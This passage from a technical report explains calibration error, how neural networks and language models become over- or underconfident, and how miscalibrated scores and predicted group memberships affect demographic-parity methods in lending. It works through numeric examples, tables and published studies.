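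Scores can also be right on average within a group but wrong for parts of it. Suppose 300 of B's applicants are self-employed and the model does not use their accounts. The true probability of repaying is 0.8 for 100 of them and 0.2 for the other 200, so 120 repay and the model gives all 300 a score of 0.4. Everyone else gets the correct score. The scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, but 100 people with an 80 per cent chance of repaying rank below people in both groups with a 50 per cent chance.

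| Error | Order within a group | Order across groups | Calibration error, everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident for everyone | Kept | Kept | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 too low in B only | Kept | Lost | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Self-employed in B averaged | Lost in B | Lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calibration error in the table is the average distance between a score and the outcome rate among people with that score. This error can be zero in every group even when the ranking is wrong, as the last row shows.

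### Expected calibration error

With real data, hardly any two people have exactly the same score, so the outcome rate at a single score is unknown. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by sorting people into bins, typically ten or fifteen, and comparing averages:

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |outcome rate in bin m − average score in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of people in bin m and n is the total.

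The formula above uses the probability of the positive outcome, which fairness methods need. Studies of image classifiers usually apply it instead to confidence, the probability the model gives to its top prediction, and compare that with how often the prediction is correct. The two versions can disagree. Suppose 100 people score 0.8 and 70 of them repay, while another 100 score 0.2 and 10 of them repay. Every score is 0.1 too high, but the model is 80 per cent confident in all 200 predictions and 160 of them are correct, so the confidence version gives zero.

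ECE is also biased, and more so in small groups. Even if a score is perfectly calibrated, the outcome rate in a bin differs from the average score by chance, and the absolute value turns every such difference into error. In a bin around score s, the standard deviation of this difference is about √(s(1 − s)/n_m), and the average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, √(s(1 − s)) averages 0.39, so the expected ECE of a perfect score is roughly

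0.31 × √(number of bins / number of people).

With ten bins, the measured calibration error of a perfectly calibrated score is about 0.10 for 100 people, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. An auditor who tests such a score on 10,000 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group would measure about ten times as much error for the minority.

Binning also biases the estimated calibration error downward, since errors within a bin can cancel. If people who score 0.41 repay 46 per cent of the time and equally many who score 0.49 repay 44 per cent of the time, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that these biases can reverse a conclusion. In one family of image models, after temperature scaling, the more accurate models had either lower or higher ECE depending on the number of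 bins.

There are several ways to correct for sample size:

- Use squared differences. Minderer and colleagues give the exact bias of the squared difference in a bin, which for outcomes Y and scores S equals Var(Y − S)/n_m. The auditor can estimate this from the data and subtract it.
- Simulate a perfect score. The auditor keeps each group's real scores, draws random outcomes with those probabilities and computes the ECE many times. The group's actual ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is clearly above the simulated values.
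- Compare equal numbers. Drawing random samples from the larger group, each the size of the smaller one, gives both groups about the same sampling noise if their scores have similar distributions.

None of these stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling within a bin. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses SmoothECE, which averages errors over neighbouring scores instead of fixed bins, though a small sample still adds noise to the estimate.

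The Brier score, an average squared error, needs no bins and has no small-sample bias, but it also penalizes uninformative scores. In the example population, the base-rate scores, 0.5 for A and 0.38 for B, are perfectly calibrated but have a Brier score of about 0.24, which is worse than the 0.20 of the overconfident scores. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the Brier score alone whether a group's scores are miscalibrated or only uninformative.

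### Why cross-entropy training can produce overconfidence

A network trained on cross-entropy may not output probabilities. The true probability minimizes the expected loss, but training minimizes the average loss on a finite set of past cases, each with an outcome of 0 or 1.

In A, 400 applicants have a true repayment probability of 0.8, and 320 of them repay. If a network must give them all the same score, the best choice is 0.8, with an average loss of 0.50. A network with enough parameters can use irrelevant details, such as an unusual combination of postcode and birth date, to identify the 80 defaulters. Scoring them near 0 and everyone else near 1 reduces the training loss almost to zero. New applicants with the same true probability who score 0.99 still repay only 80 per cent of the time, so their expected loss is 0.93.

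Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe how networks become overconfident during training. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, doubling the log-odds raises this to 0.988 and cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.012. In one of their training runs, on small photographs from 100 categories, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the network's probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy. They also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks and in networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), though they do not claim to have shown causation.

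Some training choices distort probabilities even with unlimited data. When one outcome is rare, developers often give it extra weight in the loss. If positive cases count w times as much as negative ones, the expected loss for a case with true probability p is lowest at a score of wp/(wp + 1 − p) instead of p. In group B, where 38 per cent repay, giving both outcomes equal total weight requires w = 620/380, which turns a true probability of 0.5 into a score of 0.62. In group A, where half repay, w is 1 and the score stays at 0.5. Training a separate network for each group with balanced weights would therefore distort the scores differently in each group.

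*Fair-Net* (Datta and Swamidass, 2022) used networks of this kind as baselines on data about reoffending, credit default and income. Its own network has one output trained on ordinary cross-entropy and another trained on the balanced loss, and had lower ECE across sex and race subgroups than the baselines. Datta and Swamidass attribute the poor results of the separate networks to the small number of training cases in some groups, which would also make the measured ECE of those groups less reliable.

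Label smoothing has the opposite effect to memorization. The developer replaces the training outcomes 1 and 0 with, say, 0.9 and 0.1. For someone with a true probability of 0.8, the loss is then lowest at a score of 0.74, so a network that fits these targets well is underconfident.

### Image classifiers: from overconfident to underconfident

Guo and colleagues reported a confidence ECE of 4 to 10 per cent for most of the image and text classifiers they trained, and 16.5 per cent for a 110-layer network on the 100-category photographs. This surprised them because researchers in 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number for all images, reduced the 16.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent, so most of the error was one distortion shared across images.

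Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend seemed to have reversed. Some of the most accurate models, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on data similar to their training data, but neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data explained the differences between families. They concluded that architecture, meaning how the network is built, was a major factor.

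In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer architectures and found them systematically underconfident, rather than overconfident, on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2 against 81.8 per cent) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). On a freshly collected version of ImageNet, harder for all the models, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones. Harder images lower accuracy more than confidence, which narrows the gap between the two when a model is underconfident.

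On four sets of medical images, however, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. A developer therefore cannot even tell from a model's age or its results on web photographs whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. All three studies average confidence over all images, so they do not show whether errors differ between groups of people.

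### Language models before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge body of text. The result is called a base model. They then turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. This step is called instruction tuning or post-training.

Base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which they argue should already have corrected any miscalibration that the model can easily learn to correct. For example, if a model is 70 per cent confident on some set of questions but right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its cross-entropy on new text. Related theorems extend the argument to many subpopulations at once. The argument applies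 only if the model can predict how likely it is to give a particular answer before it starts writing, which it often cannot do when it reasons step by step first. In their tests, base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, while base models that reasoned first and instruction-tuned models were not.

Instruction tuning has a large effect on calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on exam questions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Formatting the question as a chat, which is how people normally use these models, raised ECE further to 0.22. Without the chat format, tuning raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.38 for the smaller Gemma model but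 only from 0.06 to 0.08 for the larger Llama.

Post-training largely replaces the goal of predicting text with the goal of producing answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and this new goal does not reward calibrated probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. The choice of training examples does not seem to be the main cause of overconfidence, since *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found it after tuning on several different datasets. In the same paper, label smoothing during tuning reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

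*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined a related problem at successive training stages of one open model, OLMo-2, by asking it to produce random answers with specified frequencies. The distance from the target frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for the base model and rose at every stage, to 0.44 at the end. Sampling is a different task from estimating a risk, but the result is consistent with the same pattern of answers becoming too concentrated.

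Some stronger models are exceptions. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) evaluated the confidence stated by models that process images. Most were overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task.

### Language models as risk scorers

Exam questions have one correct answer, so a very accurate model should be confident. In risk scoring, people with identical features can have different outcomes, so even a perfect model should often give a probability such as 0.6 or 0.3. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 language models on a task of this kind using US census records. They described each person in ten short statements about features such as age and occupation, and asked the models whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

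The language models' scores came from two kinds of prompt. With multiple-choice prompts, the score is the model's probability for the answer "above $50,000" divided by its total probability for both answers, averaged over both orders of the options. With numeric prompts, the score is the probability the model writes in its reply. The test covered 160,000 people. For comparison, logistic regression and XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, were trained on 1.5 million other records.

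| Model | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, numeric | AUC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 |

Most of the language models ranked people better, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), than a logistic regression trained on the task. But with multiple-choice prompts, every one of them had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.14.

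The base and tuned versions are miscalibrated in opposite directions. Multiple-choice scores from base models cluster around 0.5, which understates how well the models can distinguish cases, while scores from tuned models cluster near 0 and 1. Llama 3 70B went from underconfident by 0.07 on average to overconfident by 0.22 after tuning, with no change in AUC. Tuning increased the multiple-choice ECE in six of the eight pairs. Tuned models still gave scores near 0 and 1 when the prompt contained only a person's race and place of birth, which are not enough to predict income with confidence.

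Numeric prompts reduced the ECE of most tuned models but made their ranking slightly worse. Asking for a number does not always produce calibrated scores, though. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models in chat format for a percentage confidence in answers presented as the models' own, the average ECE was about 0.6. They showed that models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. A question about a stranger's income may avoid this problem because the model has not already given an answer.

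*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 31 datasets from areas including finance, medicine and transport, again without training the models on the task. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each dataset was limited to 1,000 people, but even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of only about 0.03 in a sample of that size, so chance explains little of the measured error.

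The errors differed from those in the census study. For many datasets, the scores were all too high or all too low, though the ranking was still good. The models had identified which features matter but not how common the outcome is. The lender's inflated scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 had a similar error. A fixed threshold applied to such scores selects far too many people or far too few. A model's success on one question was also a poor guide to its success on another. For GPT-4o mini, 81 per cent of the variation in AUC was between different questions about the same dataset.

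Cruz and colleagues also compared calibration across the three largest racial groups. In the two worst cases, the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, Black people received scores 0.17 and 0.13 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The test was large enough that sampling noise does not explain these gaps. A Black applicant would therefore need a higher true chance of a high income than an Asian applicant to pass the same threshold. The other models had no gaps this large, and some base models' scores were biased in favour of Black people, so the direction of the bias has to be measured for each model.

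All of these models are old, and newer ones may do better. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to estimate the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tests and found an ECE of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the prompts included the results of the other agents, and the models were estimating overall success rates rather than outcomes for individual people. That task is much easier than predicting from a short description whether a stranger will repay a loan.

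Developers already combine these scores with fairness methods. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) prompts closed language models to predict the outcome and any other variable the fairness criterion involves, then post-processes the predictions. It cites the models' sensitivity to prompt wording as a reason to calibrate them.

### When ordinary training gives group calibration

There is a strong argument that group miscalibration should be uncommon in models trained on the task itself. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a score with nearly the lowest possible loss must be nearly calibrated within groups, even if nobody asked for fairness. For squared error, the average calibration gap in group g is at most

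2 × √(excess loss / share of the population in g).

The excess loss is the score's average loss minus that of the best possible score, which uses both the features and the group. If a score is systematically too low for one group, raising it for that group would reduce the loss, so a score with a small excess loss cannot be far from calibrated.

The bound is looser for small groups because errors in their scores barely affect the average loss. Scoring 2 per cent of the population 0.2 too low adds 0.0008 to the squared loss, about as much as scoring everyone 0.03 too low. Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a group's calibration gap shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of its members in the training data.

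They state three conditions for low excess loss: the model must be flexible enough, there must be enough training data, and the features must roughly predict the group. The last condition rules out the problem with group-blind scores from the first section. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reports a real case of that problem from an audit of a financial technology company. The researchers trained a model on the lender's own features, without race or gender, and found that it was calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default. The paper notes that this can happen even when the developer is careful.

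Liu and colleagues ran logistic regression on census income data and found that the calibration curves for men and women, and for racial groups, agreed within their 95 per cent confidence intervals, even when the model did not use the group as an input. The gap between groups shrank with more training data and grew when they removed features. They did not test neural networks.

The theorem is consistent with the evidence that networks are overconfident, because it requires low loss, not just high accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, the overconfident scores in the example lead to the same decisions as the true probabilities, so their accuracy is the same. But their excess squared loss is 0.018, and at that level the theorem allows a calibration gap of up to 0.38 in each of two equal groups. The actual gap is 0.12. The argument does not apply to language models that score people without any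 training on the task, because nobody has minimized their loss on the population being scored.

Low loss does not lead to equal error rates either. Liu and colleagues prove that the conflict Kleinberg and colleagues found for calibrated scores extends to any score close enough to the best possible one. Elzayn and Goldin give an exact equation for the trade-off when a score is calibrated overall. They measure two gaps in average score between groups, one among people who repay and one among people who default. A weighted sum of these gaps, plus their summary of group miscalibration, always equals the mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of those who repay and its share of those who default.

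In the example, group A makes up 57 per cent of those who repay and 45 per cent of those who default. The constant score of 0.44 has a mean squared error of 0.246 and a total unfairness of 0.030, all of it from group miscalibration. The true probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.178 and a total unfairness of 0.022, all of it from gaps between average scores. A more accurate score has less total unfairness, but accuracy alone does not determine whether it comes from miscalibration or from gaps between average scores.

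## Demographic parity: safe when the group is known, not when it is predicted

The errors in the previous section cannot break demographic parity if the lender knows each applicant's group, because the lender can count selection rates without knowing who will repay. If the lender approves the top 40 per cent of each group by score, the selection rates are equal whether the scores are true probabilities, overconfident or random.

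*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) takes advantage of this by training a predictor on data with outcomes, then fitting the fairness correction on a second sample without them. Mean score parity in FairScoreTransformer is safe for the same reason. The scores still determine the common selection rate the lender chooses and who gets the loans, so score errors reduce accuracy.

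### Choosing the common selection rate

In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) find the best rate using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Each applicant starts at a true probability p and must be moved to 1 (a loan) or 0 (no loan). The cost of each move is the chance that the decision is wrong, which is 1 − p for a loan and p for no loan, so the total cost is the error rate.

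For a given selection rate q, the plan with the lowest expected error rate approves the applicants with the highest probabilities until a share q of the group is approved. That error rate equals the Wasserstein distance between the group's probabilities and a target distribution with a share q at 1 and the rest at 0. Parity requires the same target for every group, so the method chooses the q that minimizes the sum of these distances, weighted by group size. Xian and colleagues prove that this minimum is the lowest error rate any rule can reach under parity, for any number of groups and outcomes.

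With a finite set of scores, the calculation is a linear program. Let m_g(s, 1) be the share of group g that has score s and gets a loan, and m_g(s, 0) the share that has score s and does not. The program minimizes

Σ_g π_g × Σ_s [(1 − s) × m_g(s, 1) + s × m_g(s, 0)]

subject to three conditions:

- m_g(s, 1) + m_g(s, 0) equals the share of group g with score s;
- Σ_s m_g(s, 1) = q_g, the selection rate of group g;
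- |q_g − q_h| ≤ α for every pair of groups, where α is the permitted gap.

If the solution approves only some of the applicants who share a score, the lender chooses among them at random. The constraints use only head counts, so parity holds by construction. Whether the scores are calibrated affects only the quantity that the program minimizes.

Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad in the example population, so accuracy is the right measure. The table gives the accuracy of the best rule at several selection rates, each applied to both groups. The last row gives the accuracy the program would compute if group A's scores were correct but group B's three score levels appeared as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55 instead of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

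| Common selection rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy | 56% | 68% | 74% | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| Accuracy computed from the wrong scores | 42.5% | 56.5% | 66.5% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

With the true probabilities, the best approval rate is 40 per cent. The lender approves the 400 people at 0.8 in A and the 400 people at 0.8 or 0.5 in B. Accuracy is 74 per cent, the same as without any constraint. Approving someone at 0.5 is as likely to be right as wrong, so the lender can approve or reject these people to equalise the rates without lowering expected accuracy.

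With the wrong scores, the program approves 60 per cent of each group. Everyone in group B now seems more likely than not to repay, so extra loans to B look worthwhile, while A's applicants at 0.2 still look like bad risks. Parity holds exactly, but 200 of B's loans go to people whose true chance of repaying is 20 per cent, and accuracy falls to 68 per cent.

Parity would hold even if the scores ranked group B backwards. If B's applicants with a 0.8 chance of repaying were scored 0.2, and those with a 0.2 chance were scored 0.8, the program would still approve 60 per cent of each group, but all of B's loans would go to the 600 people least likely to repay, and accuracy would be 50 per cent. Hardt and colleagues noted that the criterion permits this kind of careless selection within one group.

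### How much accuracy wrong scores can cost

For two outcomes, Xian and colleagues prove that the error rate of their method exceeds the lowest possible under parity by at most

2 × E|S − p*|,

which is twice the average distance between scores and true probabilities. Approving someone instead of rejecting them changes expected accuracy by 2p* − 1, but the scores put this change at 2S − 1. They therefore misvalue each decision by 2|S − p*|. The method picks the fair rule that looks best according to the scores, so another fair rule can beat it only by as much as the scores misvalue the decisions on which the two rules differ.

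In the example, the average distance is 0.135, so the bound allows a loss of 27 percentage points, but the actual loss is 6. The bound is loose because it includes everyone's error, while only errors in the scores of people whose decisions change affect the loss. The rules at 40 and 60 per cent treat 200 people in B differently, each misvalued by 0.7, which comes to 7 points of accuracy across the population. (They also treat 200 people in A differently, but their scores are correct.) The higher rate seemed better by 1 point, so the real loss is 7 − 1 = 6 points.

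As with the threshold formulas, group-calibrated scores yield the most accurate fair rule that depends only on the score and the group. The lender in the example can calibrate B's scores by replacing 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55 with the repayment rate observed at each score. This restores the true probabilities and the 74 per cent accuracy. If the recalibration is imperfect, the bound still applies with perfectly recalibrated scores in place of p*, but it then measures only the loss from miscalibration.

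In the earlier example of group-calibrated scores that rank people badly, all 300 self-employed people in B score 0.4. The best common rate is still 40 per cent, but to reach it in B the lender must approve 100 of these 300 by lottery. Accuracy is 70 per cent, and recalibration cannot recover the missing 4 points because the score does not separate good borrowers from bad ones.

Parity is exact only for the people whose scores the lender used to set the thresholds. Selection rates among new applicants will differ by chance. With a target rate of 40 per cent and 100 people from a group, the selection rate among new applicants has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points; with 10,000 people it is about 0.5. In tests with logistic regression on census, crime and biography data, Xian and colleagues controlled the gap almost precisely when they had enough data. Some disparity remained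 in tasks with many groups and outcomes, which they attribute mainly to small samples. They expected calibration to improve accuracy further but did not test this.

### LinearPost: averaging the group thresholds

When the lender does not know the group, it cannot simply count loans by group. LinearPost, by Xian and Zhao, therefore combines a person's outcome score S(x) with their predicted probability of belonging to each group, ĝ_A(x) and ĝ_B(x). Under demographic parity and equal costs, it approves the person if

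S(x) ≥ ĝ_A(x) × t_A + ĝ_B(x) × t_B.

The threshold is an average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the person's predicted chance of being in each group. With two groups, this is the same rule as Menon and Williamson's instance-dependent threshold. With more than two possible decisions, LinearPost adds a penalty Σ_k ĝ_k(x) × w(y, k) to the expected error of each decision y for person x, and picks the decision with the lowest total.

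The thresholds come from a linear program. Let d(x) be the probability of approving a person with features x. The program minimizes the expected error,

E[(1 − S(X)) × d(X) + S(X) × (1 − d(X))],

subject to one condition for each group k:

|E[ĝ_k(X) × d(X)] / E[ĝ_k(X)] − q| ≤ α/2.

The fraction is the estimated selection rate of group k, which counts each person as a partial member of the group. The program has q as a variable. If every group's rate is within α/2 of q, any two groups' rates are within α of each other, so the program does not need a separate condition for every pair. Each condition has a dual value, which measures how much the optimum worsens when the condition is tightened slightly, and LinearPost computes the thresholds from these dual values. It also adds a tiny random number to each score to break ties.

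Fitting the thresholds requires only features and the two predictors, with no outcomes or group labels. Fitting took about five seconds for demographic parity on 116,515 census records.

If the group is known, ĝ_k is always 0 or 1 and the fraction is a real head count. If it is predicted, the condition only constrains an estimate. Xian and Zhao prove that the real gap is then at most α + ε, where

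ε = max over k of E|ĝ_k(X)/E[ĝ_k(X)] − g_k(X)/E[g_k(X)]|

and g_k(x) is the true probability of belonging to group k. Each probability is divided by its own average, so multiplying everyone's predicted membership of a group by the same factor has no effect. Errors in the outcome score do not appear in this bound. They cost accuracy, by at most 2 × E|S − p*| as before.

### Why ordinary calibration of the group predictor is not enough

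Suppose the lender in the example sees only each applicant's level, and its group predictor gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of being in A. This predictor is calibrated, because half of the 2,000 applicants are in A. But it makes the estimated selection rates of the two groups equal under every rule. LinearPost therefore estimates no gap and approves everyone at 0.5 or above, which is 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B.

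The real share of A at the three levels is 67, 50 and 40 per cent, so the predictor is off by 0.1 on average. Dividing this by the average membership of 0.5 gives an error of ε = 0.2, so the actual gap of 20 points equals the bound.

The group predictor has to be calibrated among people whom the rule treats alike. LinearPost's rule depends only on the outcome score and the group prediction, so it gives everyone with the same pair of values the same chance of a loan. Suppose it approves a fraction d of the people with one such pair. On average, the number of members of A it approves is d times the number of members of A with that pair. LinearPost's own count is d times the sum of their predicted probabilities. The two agree if

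P(G = A | S(X) = s, ĝ_A(X) = v) = v, for every pair (s, v) that occurs.

If this holds for every pair and every group, the estimated selection rates equal the real ones, and parity is exact when α = 0. Xian and Zhao call this multicalibration on the joint levels of the two predictors. They also prove a version of their bound for predictors that are only approximately multicalibrated. This version first averages the errors among people with the same pair of values, so errors about individuals can cancel.

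The predictor that gives 67, 50 and 40 per cent at the three levels passes this test. For the reason given in the first section, parity then requires the lender to approve the top and bottom levels at the same rate. The best such rule approves neither level and is only 56 per cent accurate.

If the features also reveal each applicant's group exactly, but the lender's predictor still outputs 67, 50 and 40 per cent, it is wrong about every applicant and ε rises to 0.95. The first bound then permits almost any disparity, but the bound based on joint levels is still zero and parity is still exact. A predictor that used the group information would let the lender apply separate group thresholds and reach 74 per cent accuracy. Calibration on the joint levels is therefore enough for parity, but high accuracy also requires an informative group predictor.

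This condition depends on the outcome score as well as the group predictor. A lender who replaces the outcome model may have to recalibrate the group predictor, even though the groups have not changed.

### Why strict limits can be expensive

An inaccurate group predictor can also exaggerate a disparity and make the lender correct a problem that does not exist. Xian and Zhao prove that if the outcome score is correct, this raises the error rate by at most

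2 × min(1 − α, ε/(α + ε)).

For a given ε, the bound grows as the permitted gap α shrinks. The proof starts from the best fair rule, whose gap is at most α + ε when measured with the wrong predictor. If the lender makes the same decision for a random share ε/(α + ε) of all applicants, the measured gap falls to at most α, because identical decisions create no gap under any group predictor. This change raises the rule's expected loss by at most twice that share, and LinearPost can do no worse than the resulting mixture.

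The worst-case example has two groups of equal size and features that reveal exactly who will repay. Half of all applicants repay, and the share is slightly higher in A than in B. Approving exactly those who repay makes no errors and has a gap of α, which is the limit, so it is already fair. But the group predictor overstates the share of A among those who repay by 2.5 percentage points, which corresponds to ε = 0.05. Each row of the table uses a different population, chosen so that this approval rule just meets the limit.

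| Permitted gap | Real share of A among those who repay | Predicted share | Good borrowers approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60% | 62.5% | 80% | 10% |
| 5 points | 52.5% | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 point | 50.5% | 53% | 17% | 42% |

In the second row, the perfect rule appears to have a gap of 10 points, but the real gap is 5. To halve the apparent gap, the lender turns away half of the people who are certain to repay. The real gap falls to 2.5 points, which is smaller than the lender intended.

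Real features are never perfect predictors and would rarely line up this badly with the group predictor's errors. Still, the example is a reason to be careful when accuracy drops steeply near zero disparity. Xian and Zhao point out that part of such a drop may come from the group predictor, and part from a real tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

### Does calibration help in practice?

Xian and Zhao tested this by running LinearPost with and without recalibration. They used the blind setting, three criteria (demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds) and five random seeds. They derived both the outcome score and the group predictor from a single model that predicted every combination of group and outcome.

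| Data | Task | Models | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | Income above $50,000, by gender | Logistic regression, boosted trees | Platt scaling |
| COMPAS | Reoffending, by race | Logistic regression, boosted trees | Platt scaling |
| ACSIncome, two groups | Income above $50,000, by gender | Logistic regression, boosted trees, small neural network | Isotonic regression |
| ACSIncome, five groups | Five income bands, by race | Logistic regression, boosted trees, small neural network | Isotonic regression |
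| BiasBios | 28 occupations from biographies, by gender | BERT, a language model | Isotonic regression |

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcome rates. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases, but needs more data. Recalibration often led to fairer decisions, higher accuracy or both, but the improvements were not consistent across datasets, models and criteria. Xian and Zhao conclude that these results partly support their theory.

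The experiment is not a clean test of the theory, which may explain some of the inconsistency. They used scikit-learn, which recalibrates each group-and-outcome probability separately and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This does not guarantee calibration on the joint levels. They also recalibrated the model on the same people they used to fit LinearPost, although they note that a separate sample would be better.

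Knowing the group helped more reliably. Models with access to it were generally more accurate than the blind models and, in most cases, fairer after LinearPost. In the blind setting, a method by Chen and colleagues that searches for its correction on data with recorded groups and outcomes could also reach smaller gaps than LinearPost, though it took much longer to run. It measures disparities directly, so it does not rely on the group predictor to count each group's members.

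### Group predictors for rules that do not exist yet

Sometimes one organisation has group data and another makes the decisions. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, ask what kind of group predictor, or proxy, the first organisation should hand over if it does not know which rule the second will choose. For demographic parity, the proxy ẑ should give nearly the right selection rate for every rule h that the second organisation might use:

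|E[z × h(X)]/E[z] − E[ẑ(X) × h(X)]/E[ẑ(X)]| ≤ δ,

where z is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. If this holds for every group, a rule that satisfies parity according to the proxy has a real gap of at most 2δ.

This is a form of multiaccuracy, which requires the average prediction to be right within each of many sets of people. Here, each set contains the people one rule would select. Xian and Zhao cite the paper for the claim that multicalibrated proxies are sufficient, but multiaccuracy is a weaker condition than multicalibration. The true probability of group membership given the features satisfies it exactly in any population. A proxy can also satisfy it while predicting individuals' groups poorly.

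The guarantee covers only the rules that the first organisation allowed for. Suppose the proxy it supplies has values of 67, 50 and 40 per cent, which are correct for every rule based on level alone. The lender approves only the 100 people at the middle level who work for a particular employer, and 90 of them are in A. The estimate based on the proxy is 50 approvals from each group, which would be perfect parity, but the lender has approved 9 per cent of A and 1 per cent of B.

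Diana and colleagues tested their proxies on six prediction tasks from New York census data, with race, age and sex as the groups. They defined fairness as equal overall error rates, so the results are only indirect evidence about demographic parity. For income prediction with age groups, their proxy worked almost as well as real ages and brought the gap in error rates close to zero. Neither a proxy that assigned each person to a single age group nor ordinary linear regression could get the gap below about 1 percentage point. On some other tasks their proxy failed and the final model was unfair, but in each case they could detect the failure while training the proxy.

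The guarantee also assumes that the people in the proxy's training data resemble the lender's applicants. If the applicants change, the proxy may miscount them, and a lender without group data may not notice. Diana and colleagues therefore recommend proxies only where collecting the real attribute is impossible.

### Names and addresses

The standard group predictor for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood:

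P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place).

The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within each race. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) note in *ℓBISG* that its uses include fair-lending enforcement and studies of health disparities.

Users often assign each person to the most likely race and discard the probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues measured the effect on Florida voters, whose records include self-reported race. Assigning each voter to the most likely race overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system in commercial use that keeps the probabilities.

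Hard labels distort disparities too. If, within each race and place, a person's name has no bearing on the decision, Chasalow and colleagues show that the measured gap in a given place is

real gap × (1 − e_A − e_B),

where e_A and e_B are the shares of wrong labels among people labelled A and B. With 15 per cent wrong in each, a real gap of 20 points looks like 14. But *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that studies using BISG often overestimate disparities, which could happen if differences between places outweigh this effect. It also finds that the results depend heavily on arbitrary choices, such as how probable a race must be before the analyst assigns it.

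Group predictors that learn only from lists of names can be badly miscalibrated. Chasalow and colleagues had a language model list typical Asian surnames, then trained a classifier to predict whether a name would be on the list. The list included "Lee", so similar names got high scores. But most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black, and the classifier does not account for how small Florida's Asian population is. Their method, ℓBISG, corrects for this by comparing where different kinds of names occur with where members of each group live.

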